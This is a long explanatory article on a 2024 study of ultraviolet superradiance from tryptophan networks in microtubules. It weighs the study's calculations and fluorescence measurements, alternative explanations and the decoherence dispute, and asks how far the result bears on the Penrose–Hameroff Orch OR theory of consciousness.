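# Tryptophan superradiance in microtubules and the dispute over Penrose–Hameroff quantum consciousness

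## What are microtubules, superradiance and the Penrose–Hameroff theory?

Superradiance is a collective emission of light in which a group of molecules radiates faster than any one of them could alone. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (April 2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated that molecules of the amino acid tryptophan should produce superradiance in microtubules, which are protein filaments found in neurons and other cells. They also measured the fluorescence of microtubules from pig brain and took the result as confirmation. The paper makes no claim about consciousness, but supporters of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR) took it as evidence for their theory. Orch OR, developed in the 1990s by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, traces conscious experience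 to quantum events in microtubules. On the *Orch OR* page of his website, Hameroff cites an earlier calculation of the same effect and writes that superradiance in microtubules supports the theory and "could be essential for consciousness". Critics deny that the fluorescence of a protein filament bears on consciousness at all.

### Microtubules and their tryptophans

A microtubule is a hollow tube about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. It is made of tubulin, a protein with two slightly different versions, alpha and beta. One of each joins to form a tubulin dimer, which is 8 nanometres long. Dimers stack end to end into strands, and usually 13 strands lie side by side to close the tube. Neighbouring strands are slightly offset, so a path around the wall winds like the thread of a screw, with 13 dimers per turn.

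Cell biologists know microtubules mainly for mechanical work. They hold the cell in shape, and when it divides, they form the spindle that pulls the two sets of chromosomes apart. Motor proteins carry cargo along them, which in a neuron includes supplies for the synapses. Microtubules do this kind of work in every cell with a nucleus, including yeast and liver cells, but neurons are unusually rich in tubulin, the protein that forms them. In *Consciousness in the universe*, a long review of their theory, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) estimate that each neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins. Neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can stay assembled indefinitely, whereas most cells keep taking theirs apart and rebuilding them.

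Each tubulin dimer holds eight tryptophans, so one turn of the tube holds 104, and a microtubule 800 nanometres long, about 100 turns, holds 10,400. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light near 280 nanometres and fluoresces at longer wavelengths. Other amino acids in tubulin absorb in the same region, including 35 tyrosines per dimer. *On the existence of superradiant excitonic states in microtubules* (Celardo, Angeli and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of the 2024 study, left these out because they couple weakly to light. The strength of this coupling depends on the transition dipole, which has a direction as well as a size. Its size is 6.0 debye for tryptophan and 1.2 for tyrosine, and the emission rate grows with the square of the size. The protein holds each tryptophan at a particular position and angle, in a pattern that repeats every turn, and collective emission depends on that kind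 of order.

### Superradiance

A single excited tryptophan that can lose its energy only as light does so after 1.9 nanoseconds on average. The corresponding rate is written γ. In 1954 the American physicist Robert Dicke pointed out that identical emitters cannot be treated separately if they are much closer together than the wavelength of the light. The light doesn't reveal which emitter it came from, so quantum mechanics requires adding the amplitudes for the different possibilities before squaring the total.

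Two molecules with parallel dipoles are enough to see the consequence. Write |1⟩ for the state in which the first molecule holds the excitation and |2⟩ for the state in which the second does. Each alone emits with some amplitude a, and γ is proportional to a². But the pair can also be in either of two shared states:

|+⟩ = (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2  and  |−⟩ = (|1⟩ − |2⟩)/√2

In |+⟩ the amplitudes add to (a + a)/√2 = √2·a, and squaring gives an emission rate of 2γ. In |−⟩ they cancel, so the rate is zero. Two tryptophans would therefore emit after 0.95 nanoseconds on average in |+⟩ and never in |−⟩. An excitation that starts on one molecule is an equal superposition of both states. Half the time, the pair emits it as light at the rate 2γ. The other half, it stays until the molecules lose the energy through nonradiative decay, which releases it as heat or by another route that emits no light.

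With N molecules, the same sum gives one bright state with amplitude N·a/√N = √N·a, and so a decay rate of Nγ. Celardo and colleagues note that the rates of all N states must add up to Nγ, so in this ideal case the other N − 1 states are dark. Real arrangements fall between this case and independent emission, where every state decays at γ. A state that decays faster than γ is superradiant, and one that decays more slowly is subradiant. Because the rates average γ, a system with superradiant states must also have subradiant ones. Absorption is the reverse of emission, so a state that emits quickly also absorbs quickly.

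The enhancement can be at most a factor of N, and several things reduce it. One is the angle between the dipoles. If the two dipoles above stand at an angle θ to each other, the rates become γ(1 + cos θ) and γ(1 − cos θ), so at right angles there is no enhancement. When Celardo and colleagues kept the tryptophans of their model microtubule in place but pointed the dipoles in random directions, the strongly superradiant state disappeared. Size also limits the enhancement, because the bright state's rate grows with N only until the structure is about as long as the wavelength, and then levels off. A 280-nanometre length of microtubule contains about 35 turns and some 3,600 tryptophans. Finally, the molecules need nearly equal excitation energies. Their surroundings in the protein make these energies differ slightly, which is called static disorder. If the differences are larger than the coupling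 between molecules, the excitation becomes confined to a few of them and the shared state breaks up.

Physicists also use the word superradiance for a flash of light from many excited emitters. If a strong pulse excites all N emitters at once, the first photons come out at the ordinary rate, but each emission leaves the remaining emitters more closely in step. The light builds up to a flash whose peak intensity grows as N² and whose duration shrinks as 1/N. The microtubule calculations instead concern one excitation shared among many tryptophans, which produces at most one photon, but sooner than a lone tryptophan would. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, the preprint of the 2024 paper, justify this choice by the extreme faintness of the light that cells produce themselves. The single-photon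 form has a close classical counterpart in radio antennas. Two neighbouring antennas driven in step radiate more than twice the power of one, and driven in opposition they nearly cancel. Both forms of superradiance are standard physics, but researchers still had to show that the single-photon form survives in a warm, irregular protein.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

Hameroff had been studying microtubules since the 1970s, at first for their role in cell division. They seemed to respond to anaesthetics, which led him to suspect that they had something to do with consciousness, according to New Scientist (2024). Penrose, a mathematician, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding goes beyond anything a computation can achieve and must therefore draw on a physical process that no computer could reproduce.

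He looked for that process in an unsolved problem of quantum mechanics. Left alone, a quantum system evolves smoothly and predictably under the Schrödinger equation, and it can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. When someone measures it, one outcome appears, apparently at random. The equation does not describe this jump, and physicists disagree about whether it is a real event. Penrose holds that it is, and that gravity causes it with no observer involved. This is objective reduction. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two ways at once, and he proposes that such a state is unstable and collapses after an average time

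τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object, E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy of it out of the other's gravitational field, from full overlap to the actual separation. The more mass the superposition displaces, the shorter it lasts. Hameroff and Penrose reckon that an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Like a radioactive half-life, τ is an average, and individual collapses come earlier or later.

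The theory needs something in the brain with a suitable mass, between that of an electron and that of a cat, and Hameroff proposed tubulin. In 1996, Hameroff and Penrose suggested in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* that each tubulin can take two shapes, depending on where an electron sits in a water-repelling pocket of the protein, and that it can be in both shapes at once. *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, a 2009 conference abstract, rejected the scheme on biological grounds, focusing on the need for tubulins to switch shape coherently and fast. By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose had dropped the shape changes and placed the superposition in the electron clouds of ring-shaped amino acids, whose dipoles could point one way, the other way or both. Tryptophan is one of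 these amino acids, which is why an optical effect in tryptophan interests the theory's supporters. Electrons weigh too little to matter for gravity, so the later version relies on their effect on nearby atomic nuclei. An electron that shifts by a nanometre should drag these nuclei along by a few millionths of a nanometre, about the width of a nucleus.

Hameroff and Penrose accept that this kind of collapse would happen everywhere, in rocks as well as brains. They associate every collapse with a brief "proto-conscious" experience that has no content or meaning, but they hold that full consciousness requires the collapse to be orchestrated. In the 1996 paper, they proposed that proteins attached to the microtubules do this by tuning the quantum oscillations and so influencing the possible outcomes. In the 2014 review, they added signals arriving at the synapses. In the theory, the superposition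 has to carry and process information, as a quantum computer does, and keep its coherence, the definite phase relation between its parts, until it reaches the gravitational threshold. If it becomes entangled with its surroundings first, their displaced mass triggers the collapse and makes the outcome random. Otherwise, the collapse is a conscious moment, and the tubulin states it selects influence whether the neuron fires.

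How often this happens depends on τ. Hameroff and Penrose usually set it at 25 milliseconds, which gives 40 conscious moments a second. They chose that value to match gamma synchrony, a rhythm of 30 to 90 cycles a second in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They regard gamma synchrony as the best measurable correlate of consciousness. They then use that value to calculate how much tubulin must take part.

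A τ of 25 milliseconds requires an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. For a carbon nucleus displaced by its own width, Hameroff and Penrose use Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius, which they set at 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This gives about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules per nucleus, so reaching the required E_G takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin dimer weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so that is a few times 10¹⁰ tubulins. The published figures are roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ for 25 milliseconds and about 10⁹ for 500 milliseconds. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would span 20,000 neurons, all in a single coherent state. The answer would change if the calculation treated the mass as spread smoothly through the protein or as separate protons and neutrons, and Hameroff and Penrose call their numbers "extremely rough".

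The same review offers a second version, in which each collapse needs only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Two quantum oscillations of nearly equal frequency produce a slow beat at the difference between them, as two slightly mistuned strings do. Oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second, and in this version the beat is the conscious rhythm. But a shorter τ means a larger E_G, and the review estimates that about a billion neurons, one per cent of the brain, would have to take part. Scaling from the 25-millisecond figure gives 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, or about 5 per cent of all the tubulin in those neurons instead of 0.1 per cent. The review calls the older scheme "provisional" and the new one tentative.

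### Established physics and conjecture

Superposition, entanglement and the structure of microtubules are not in dispute, and the measurement problem that Penrose started from is real. Objective reduction is a conjecture about how to solve that problem. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose wrote that no experiment was yet precise enough to test it. A suitable experiment would hold a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across in two places at once, an atomic nucleus's width apart, for seconds or minutes. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, report that an experiment has since ruled out a related model by the physicist Lajos Diósi, which predicts that collapsing matter gives off radiation. Penrose's version predicts no radiation, so the experiment neither rules it out nor supports it.

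Even if gravity does collapse superpositions, Orch OR makes further assumptions that would remain unresolved. The formula gives the average time to a collapse but does not determine the outcome. Penrose's argument about understanding depends on a separate hypothesis that the outcome is neither random nor computable. Hameroff and Penrose also assume, as a basic feature of nature, that a collapse comes with an experience. According to New Scientist, critics complained when the theory appeared that it linked consciousness to quantum mechanics merely because both are mysterious. Gassab and colleagues, who do not try to prove or disprove such theories, conclude that the step from events in microtubules to perception and self-awareness "remains speculative".

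## What did the 2024 study calculate and measure, and did it show superradiance?

Babcock and colleagues calculated enhancements of hundreds or thousands of times the emission rate of a single tryptophan for microtubules and larger structures built from them. They measured a much smaller increase in a different quantity, the share of absorbed light that tryptophans re-emit, which was higher in microtubules than in separate tubulin dimers. Superradiance could cause this increase, but so could a change in the protein that reduces nonradiative decay. Fluorescence lifetimes could help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not measure them.

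### The calculation

The calculation starts from the atomic structure of tubulin in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. This structure gives the position and direction of every tryptophan dipole in one dimer. Arranging copies of the dimer around a tube gives the same information for a whole microtubule. Celardo and colleagues had already done this for single microtubules. The 2024 study extended the method to centrioles, barrel-shaped structures of 27 microtubules that help organise cell division. It also modelled bundles of 7 to 91 microtubules like those in axons, the long fibres of neurons. The largest models contained more than 100,000 tryptophans.

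If |n⟩ is the state in which tryptophan n holds the shared excitation, the Hamiltonian that Babcock and colleagues used is

H = Σₙ (E₀ − iγ/2)|n⟩⟨n| + Σₘ≠ₙ (Ωₘₙ − iΥₘₙ/2)|m⟩⟨n|

Here E₀ is the energy of a 280-nanometre photon and γ is the emission rate of one tryptophan. Ωₘₙ is the coupling that moves the excitation between two molecules, and Υₘₙ measures how much their emitted waves reinforce or cancel each other. Both depend on the distance between the dipoles and on their angles. This Hamiltonian is non-Hermitian. Unlike an ordinary Hamiltonian, it does not keep the total probability at 1, because the excitation can leave the network as a photon. Its eigenvalues have the form E_j − iΓ_j/2, where E_j is the energy of a collective state and Γ_j is its emission rate. For two parallel dipoles very close together, Υ approaches γ and the two emission rates approach 2γ and zero, as in the earlier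 two-molecule example.

In a single microtubule 320 nanometres long, the brightest state emits light about 500 times faster than a lone tryptophan, in 3.9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) instead of 1.9 nanoseconds. In centrioles, the speedup levels off at about 4,000 times. The thickest axon bundles were too large to compute directly, so Babcock and colleagues extrapolated from smaller bundles and projected a speedup of almost 7,000 times.

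These figures assume that all tryptophans have the same excitation energy. To add static disorder, Babcock and colleagues drew each energy at random from a band 200 cm⁻¹ wide, which is close to the thermal energy at room temperature (about 207 cm⁻¹). The enhancement in a centriole then fell from about 3,600 to about 20. Longer centrioles kept a larger fraction of their enhancement at a given level of disorder, an effect known as cooperative robustness.

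The model includes only tryptophan, and only its strongest electronic transition. It treats disorder as fixed in time, although real proteins move constantly, and it assumes the same nonradiative rate for every tryptophan, whether in a dimer or a centriole. It also omits molecular vibrations, which may be the most serious gap. Tubulin absorbs most strongly at 277 nanometres but fluoresces most strongly at about 327, so an excited tryptophan typically loses about 5,500 cm⁻¹ of energy to its surroundings before it emits. By then its energy no longer matches that of most unexcited neighbours, which makes it harder for them to share the excitation. Babcock and colleagues point out that the absorption and emission bands still overlap near 300 nanometres, but they accept that better models must include the coupling between excitations and vibrations.

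### From emission rates to quantum yield

The experiment could not observe the individual rates Γ_j. Babcock and colleagues therefore used the model to predict the quantum yield,

Y = Γ/(Γ + Γ_nr)

where Γ_nr is the rate of nonradiative decay. They assumed that the excitation reaches thermal equilibrium before it ends, so that it is more likely to be in a state of low energy, and they used the average emission rate over all states as Γ. In a long microtubule the brightest state lies near the bottom of the energy range, which raises this average and with it the yield.

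The predicted rise is modest because the emission rates of all the states must average γ. If the excitation were equally likely to be in any state, assembly would not change the yield. The yield changes only because thermal equilibrium slightly favours low-energy states. In the centriole model, the energies lie within about 100 cm⁻¹ of E₀, so this preference can raise the average emission rate by at most a factor of e^(100/207), or about 1.6, however bright the brightest state is. In a bundle of 91 microtubules, going from 10,000 to 100,000 tryptophans raised the predicted yield by about 1 per cent.

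Disorder barely changed the predicted yield, even when it was strong enough to cut the centriole's enhancement from 3,600 to 20. Disorder spreads the brightness of one state over others of similar energy, which leaves the thermal average almost unchanged. Babcock and colleagues count this as a strength, since the effect should survive in warm, irregular proteins. But it makes the yield a poor test of whether strongly superradiant states exist, because a network with an enhancement of 20 would have nearly the same yield as one with an enhancement of thousands.

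### The measurement

Babcock and colleagues bought tubulin dimers and ready-made microtubules, both from pig brain. The microtubules averaged 2 micrometres long, and the drug taxol kept them from falling apart. Scattered light and impurities prevented measurements on larger structures, so the figures for centrioles and axon bundles are theoretical.

The team compared each sample's fluorescence with that of free tryptophan, whose yield is known, and divided by the fraction of light the sample absorbed. They averaged the spectra of five fresh solutions of each kind.

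| Sample | Yield at 280 nm, all absorption (%) | Yield at 280 nm, tryptophan's share (%) | Yield at 295 nm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin dimers | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 10.3 ± 0.8 to 12.0 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

The quantum yield reported for microtubules depends on a correction for scattering. Microtubules scatter some light out of the beam, and the instrument records it as absorbed, which makes the yield look too low. To estimate the scattering, Babcock and colleagues fitted a curve to measurements between 307 and 800 nanometres, where tubulin hardly absorbs, and extended it to shorter wavelengths. They got a yield of 12.0 per cent when they subtracted the whole curve and 10.3 per cent when they subtracted nothing, and treated these as upper and lower limits.

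The team made a second correction for light absorbed by other amino acids. They estimated that tryptophan accounts for 49 per cent of tubulin's absorption at 280 nanometres and tyrosine for almost all the rest, and scaled the absorbance to match. This raised the limits for microtubules to 15.7 ± 1.3 and 19.5 ± 2.8 per cent, which average 17.6 per cent. Without this correction, microtubules are brighter than dimers but no brighter than free tryptophan.

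*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026), an independent researcher's synthesis that argues for directly measuring quantum coherence in microtubules, gives a 2.6-fold rise from dimers to microtubules. This figure exaggerates the effect because it compares the unweighted 6.8 per cent for dimers with the weighted 17.6 per cent for microtubules. When both are weighted the same way, the rise is about 1.7-fold.

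The weighting also assumes that energy absorbed by tyrosine does not come out as tryptophan fluorescence. But tyrosine can pass energy to tryptophan, and if it does so more efficiently in a microtubule than in a dimer, the weighted yield rises without any change in how tryptophan emits. The measurement at 295 nanometres avoids this problem because tryptophan accounts for almost all the absorption there. At that wavelength, the yield is 35 per cent higher in microtubules than in dimers, compared with 66 per cent higher at 280 nanometres. The difference at 295 nanometres is 3.8 percentage points, a little under twice the combined error if the two errors are independent, while at 280 nanometres it is about three times the combined error.

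Two other comparisons with the model are less favourable. The model predicts that the yield will rise by just under 10 per cent when eight tryptophans come together in a dimer, but the measured yield fell. The fall was clear at 280 nanometres but within the error at 295. Babcock and colleagues attribute it to nonradiative processes in the protein. The earlier calculations also predicted that absorption would sharpen and shift to lower energy in microtubules. In the measurements, dimers and microtubules both absorb most strongly at 277 ± 0.5 nanometres, and their fluorescence bands have the same width within the error. The team calls the shift and sharpening small compared with the natural width of the bands.

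### Faster emission or smaller losses

A higher yield means that Γ has grown relative to Γ_nr, but it does not show which of them changed. For the yield to rise from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent, Γ/Γ_nr must rise from 0.119 to 0.214, a factor of 1.8. Superradiance could cause this by making emission 1.8 times faster, but the yield would rise by the same amount if emission were unchanged and nonradiative decay were 44 per cent slower.

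The lifetime of the excited state, 1/(Γ + Γ_nr), differs between these cases. Faster emission would shorten it by about 8 per cent, because emission is only a small part of the total decay. Slower nonradiative decay would lengthen it by about 66 per cent. For the smaller rise at 295 nanometres, the lifetime would be 4 per cent shorter with faster emission or 35 per cent longer with slower nonradiative decay.

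Babcock and colleagues say they did not measure lifetimes because the decays range from femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond) to nanoseconds, and no single instrument covers that range. They add that tryptophan's decay does not follow a single exponential curve, so even lifetime data would not give a reliable emission rate. They call for caution for this reason in the published paper, but did not in the 2023 preprint. In the published abstract, they still describe the predicted enhancement as "confirmed by our experiments".

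Babcock and colleagues argue that the microtubule is unlikely to slow nonradiative decay, because packing tryptophan into the simpler dimer already seems to speed it up. This argument is weak because assembly changes the surroundings of particular tryptophans. Several sit near the surfaces where dimers meet, and a contact that shields one from water or from a neighbouring chemical group could slow its nonradiative decay. Babcock and colleagues also note that tryptophan's yield in different proteins ranges from about a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value. A rise from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent is well within that range. Taxol was present only in the microtubule samples, so it may also have contributed to the rise by changing the protein's shape.

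### Energy migration and measured lifetimes

Another group had already measured tryptophan lifetimes in both dimers and microtubules. Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, wanted to know how far an excitation travels before it ends. Hameroff and Penrose are among the paper's authors. The team attached a dye that takes energy from tryptophan to some of the dimers, assembled these into microtubules with unlabelled ones, and excited the tryptophans at 305 nanometres, where tyrosine does not absorb. The more dye they added, the shorter the tryptophan lifetime became. From this they estimated a diffusion constant D and a diffusion length

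L = √(4Dτ)

where τ is the lifetime. The result was 6.6 ± 0.1 nanometres in microtubules and about 4 in free tubulin.

In a simulation where energy hops between tryptophans and tyrosines by ordinary dipole coupling, it travelled only 1.5 nanometres, compared with 6.6 nanometres in the experiment. Kalra and colleagues suggest that some of the molecules are too close together for the simple dipole formula, or that they share excitations over short distances. They call 6.6 nanometres an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is slightly less than the length of one dimer, whereas energy travels 20 to 80 nanometres through chlorophyll, which evolved to transfer it. Energy can migrate 6.6 nanometres by random hops, without any phase relation between distant molecules, so the experiment does not test superradiance. The brightest states in the 2024 model also extend much further, over hundreds of nanometres.

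Two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, reduced the diffusion length to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. This result attracted attention because Orch OR holds that anaesthetics act on microtubules. But picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the energy transfer to the dye, so the effect is not specific to drugs that cause unconsciousness. Kalra and colleagues think cells are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to collect light.

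Their figures allow a rough test of the 2024 result. A diffusion length of 6.64 nanometres and a diffusion constant of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ square centimetres per second imply a lifetime of 3.5 nanoseconds in microtubules, compared with 4.2 nanoseconds by the same calculation for free tubulin. Starting from 4.2, the lifetime in microtubules should be 3.9 nanoseconds if faster emission alone explains the 2024 result, or 7.0 if slower nonradiative decay alone does. The implied 3.5 therefore favours faster emission. If the two laboratories' samples are comparable, tryptophan emits about twice as fast in microtubules as in free tubulin.

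But the evidence is weak. The average lifetimes include a component for scattered light, which probably shortens the microtubule average because microtubules scatter more light. The two samples also contained different additives, calcium in one and taxol in the other. Some tryptophans in a dimer may lose their energy too quickly for the instrument to detect. If assembly made those tryptophans fluoresce, the yield would rise without the 66 per cent increase in average lifetime.

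### The strength of the dipole

Measured lifetimes also raise a problem for the calculation. With the model's dipole of 6 debye, emission alone would take 1.9 nanoseconds, so at a yield of 12.4 per cent tryptophan's lifetime would have to be 0.24 nanoseconds. The simulation in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (Kalra, Benny and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 paper, used a decay rate from a standard textbook that corresponds to 3.3 nanoseconds, more than ten times longer.

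A smaller dipole, such as the 2.07 debye that Kalra and colleagues calculated, would remove most of the discrepancy. Because emission rates grow with the square of the dipole, a lone tryptophan would emit about eight times more slowly, and its actual lifetime would be about 2 nanoseconds. The enhancement of 4,000 in an ideal centriole would stay the same, since it is a ratio and every coupling shrinks by the same factor. But the couplings between neighbours would drop from about 60 cm⁻¹ to 7, making the shared states much more vulnerable to disorder. The energies in the centriole model would then lie within about 12 cm⁻¹ of E₀, and thermal averaging could speed up emission by at most 6 per cent. The preprint's value of 2.77 debye would allow 11 per cent. Both are far below the 80 per cent that the yields at 280 nanometres require, so the model could not account for the measurement with either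 dipole.

The abstract of the 2024 paper also mentions dark states that last "tens of seconds". The longest lifetime that Babcock and colleagues list in the preprint is 13.9 seconds, for a bundle of seven microtubules. That lifetime accounts only for decay by light emission. Nonradiative decay, at the 2024 paper's rate of 0.0193 cm⁻¹, ends an excitation after about 0.3 nanoseconds, whether the state is bright or dark. In the 13.9-second state, only about one excitation in 50 billion would emit a photon. Even with the longer lifetimes from other measurements, an excitation would last only a few nanoseconds.

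### Quantum emitters or classical dipoles

Even a clear measurement of faster collective emission might not require quantum mechanics to explain it. Let cₙ be the amplitude for finding the excitation on tryptophan n. In the model these amplitudes change according to

iħ dcₙ/dt = (E₀ − iγ/2)cₙ + Σₘ≠ₙ (Ωₙₘ − iΥₙₘ/2)cₘ

A set of classical charges on springs, each weakly damped and driven by the fields of the others, follows the same equation. In the classical version, |cₙ|² is the energy in one oscillator rather than the probability of finding the excitation there, but the collective frequencies and decay rates are identical. Quantum mechanics is still needed to explain why tryptophan absorbs at 280 nanometres and how strong its dipole is, but the same is true of any coloured molecule.

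Counting photons would distinguish a single excitation from a classical wave. The one photon from a single excitation should never trigger both of two detectors placed behind a half-silvered mirror, whereas a classical wave could. But a lone excited tryptophan would also emit only one photon, so this test would not show that many molecules share the excitation.

Echternach, who favours a quantum explanation, says it is still untested whether the fluorescence "definitively implies superradiance". According to Echternach, two 2026 reviews, one by Gassab and Craddock and one by Bilezikian and colleagues, also leave open whether classical photophysics can explain the optical measurements on microtubules or whether a collective or quantum description is needed.

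## Does ultraviolet superradiance support the Penrose–Hameroff theory?

The 2024 result gives Orch OR limited support. If the extra fluorescence comes from superradiance, tryptophans in a warm, wet protein can share an excitation, which weakens the objection that no collective quantum effect could survive there. But Orch OR also needs a superposition that lasts long enough and displaces enough mass to collapse under gravity, and that influences neurons. The 2024 study provides no evidence for any of these, and a shared ultraviolet excitation displaces far too little mass.

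### The supporters' case

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College, cites the 2024 measurements as direct evidence of superradiance at room temperature, and adds that the effect grew when tubulin joined into larger structures. He says that critics had called lasting quantum states in the brain extremely implausible, and argues that experiments of this kind "strongly support the physical plausibility" of the theory. He doesn't claim that the fluorescence is itself conscious.

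Wiest also draws on evidence from anaesthesia. The potency of inhaled anaesthetics correlates closely with how well they dissolve in olive oil, which suggests that they all act at a similar oily site. A modelling study reproduced this pattern by assuming that the site is in tubulin. Kalra and colleagues found that anaesthetics reduce how far energy migrates in microtubules, which Wiest cites as well. He also cites reports from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group that microtubule resonances span several neurons and influence their membrane voltage.

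In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hameroff and his co-authors go further and describe microtubules as "fractal time crystals", whose oscillations repeat a similar pattern from kilohertz to terahertz frequencies. If so, fast events in the protein might connect to the brain's much slower rhythms. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, reply that independent confirmation of these oscillations would establish unusual physics in microtubules but would not connect it to experience.

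Philip Kurian, who led the 2024 study, places the work within the question "What is Life?" and does not mention consciousness in *The Kurian Lab and coworkers publish their research on quantum biology*, an announcement by The Guy Foundation, one of his funders. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) cites his estimate that superradiant protein fibres could perform about 10¹³ operations a second, compared with 10³ for a neuron's electrical impulses. This estimates how fast such a fibre could change state, but does not show that the changes carry out a computation or produce consciousness.

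### How long a shared excitation lasts

In the 2024 calculations, the brightest state lasts 3.9 picoseconds in a single microtubule and about 0.27 picoseconds in the thickest axon bundle. The second lifetime is about eleven orders of magnitude shorter than the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR usually assumes.

Roeloffs and Tuszynski treat this speed as an advantage. They put superradiant emission at about 0.2 picoseconds and thermal disturbance at about 10 picoseconds, so the quantum process could finish before heat disrupts it. But it finishes by emitting the photon, after which the tryptophans no longer share an excitation. The 0.2-picosecond figure also depends on nearly identical tryptophans. With the static disorder that Babcock and colleagues used, a centriole's enhancement fell to about 20, which corresponds to an emission time of 95 picoseconds, well after thermal disturbance would have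 set in.

Roeloffs and Tuszynski also argue that larger networks resist disorder better, which would reverse the usual rule that larger quantum systems lose coherence faster. But the 2024 calculations showed resistance only to static disorder. They did not model decoherence, which happens when a system becomes entangled with its changing surroundings.

Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated how the coherence itself changes over time. They described the eight tryptophans of one dimer with a density matrix ρ. Its diagonal entries give the probability of finding the excitation on each tryptophan, and its off-diagonal entries record the phase relations between them. The matrix changes according to

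dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] + Σⱼ (LⱼρLⱼ† − ½Lⱼ†Lⱼρ − ½ρLⱼ†Lⱼ)

where H moves the excitation between tryptophans and each Lⱼ represents a collective way of emitting the photon. The sizes of the off-diagonal entries, added together, measure the coherence.

When the simulation started in the brightest state, coherence fell sharply within about a nanosecond and was mostly gone by five nanoseconds. It stayed high for the full 80 nanoseconds when the simulation started in the darkest state. Coherence never developed when the excitation was spread evenly over the tryptophans with no phase relation between them. When the excitation began on a single tryptophan, the outcome depended on which one.

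These times are optimistic, because the model includes no loss except emission. Nonradiative decay would end most excitations within a few nanoseconds, even in the darkest state. In a separate calculation for a microtubule of 100 turns, disorder broke up the brightest state and removed most of its speed advantage over a single dimer. Gassab and colleagues do not assume that ultraviolet excitations carry out neural computation. They suggest any effect on the cell would probably be indirect, for example through changes in transport or in the binding of other proteins.

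In the faster version of Orch OR, a collapse takes 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is within a few times the lifetime of an excited tryptophan. But this version proposes that brain rhythms are linked to a slow beat between two fast oscillations, and these can produce a 40-hertz beat only if they keep a steady phase for about 25 milliseconds. Ultraviolet excitations last only nanoseconds, so the beat would have to come from some other oscillation in the microtubule.

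### The decoherence dispute

The best-known estimate of decoherence in microtubules is much older than the superradiance result. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a "kink", a boundary between stretches of a microtubule with opposite electrical polarisation. He assumed that it carries about 940 elementary charges and is in two places at once, at least a microtubule's width apart. A nearby ion feels a different force depending on where the kink is, so the two become entangled. The superposition then lasts about

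τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(NCq²s)

where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, N the number of displaced charges, C the Coulomb constant, q the elementary charge and s the separation between the two positions. With a and s both about 24 nanometres, Tegmark obtained 10⁻¹³ seconds. He counted only the nearest ion and ignored collisions with water, both of which should make the estimate too long.

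Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Orch OR contains no such kink. In their version of the theory, the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, one femtometre (a millionth of a nanometre). Using that separation in Tegmark's formula lengthens the time to about two microseconds. After further corrections for the type of charge and the electrical properties of the surroundings, they estimated a time between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

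The femtometre correction is harder to defend for the current version of Orch OR, in which the nuclei move by femtometres but the electrons that drag them move by about a nanometre. Nearby ions respond to the electrons' charge. For a single electron displaced by a nanometre, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of roughly two nanoseconds. Screening by the protein and water would lengthen this time, but displacing more charges would shorten it, and the theory requires billions of tubulins in one state.

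Tegmark's formula also has the odd implication that coherence lasts longer at higher temperatures. The 2002 reply criticized the formula for this. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper that examines both sides, finds that criticism mistaken about the temperature regime.

Supporters also object more broadly that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, which Wiest calls "equivalent to death", whereas living cells constantly take in energy. In the 1960s the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that a steady supply of energy could make many vibrating dipoles settle into one coherent motion, somewhat as a laser does with light. Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues analysed this mechanism in 2009 and concluded that it could not produce the coherent states Orch OR needs at body temperature. Wiest objects that they modelled a one-dimensional chain of molecules instead of a tube.

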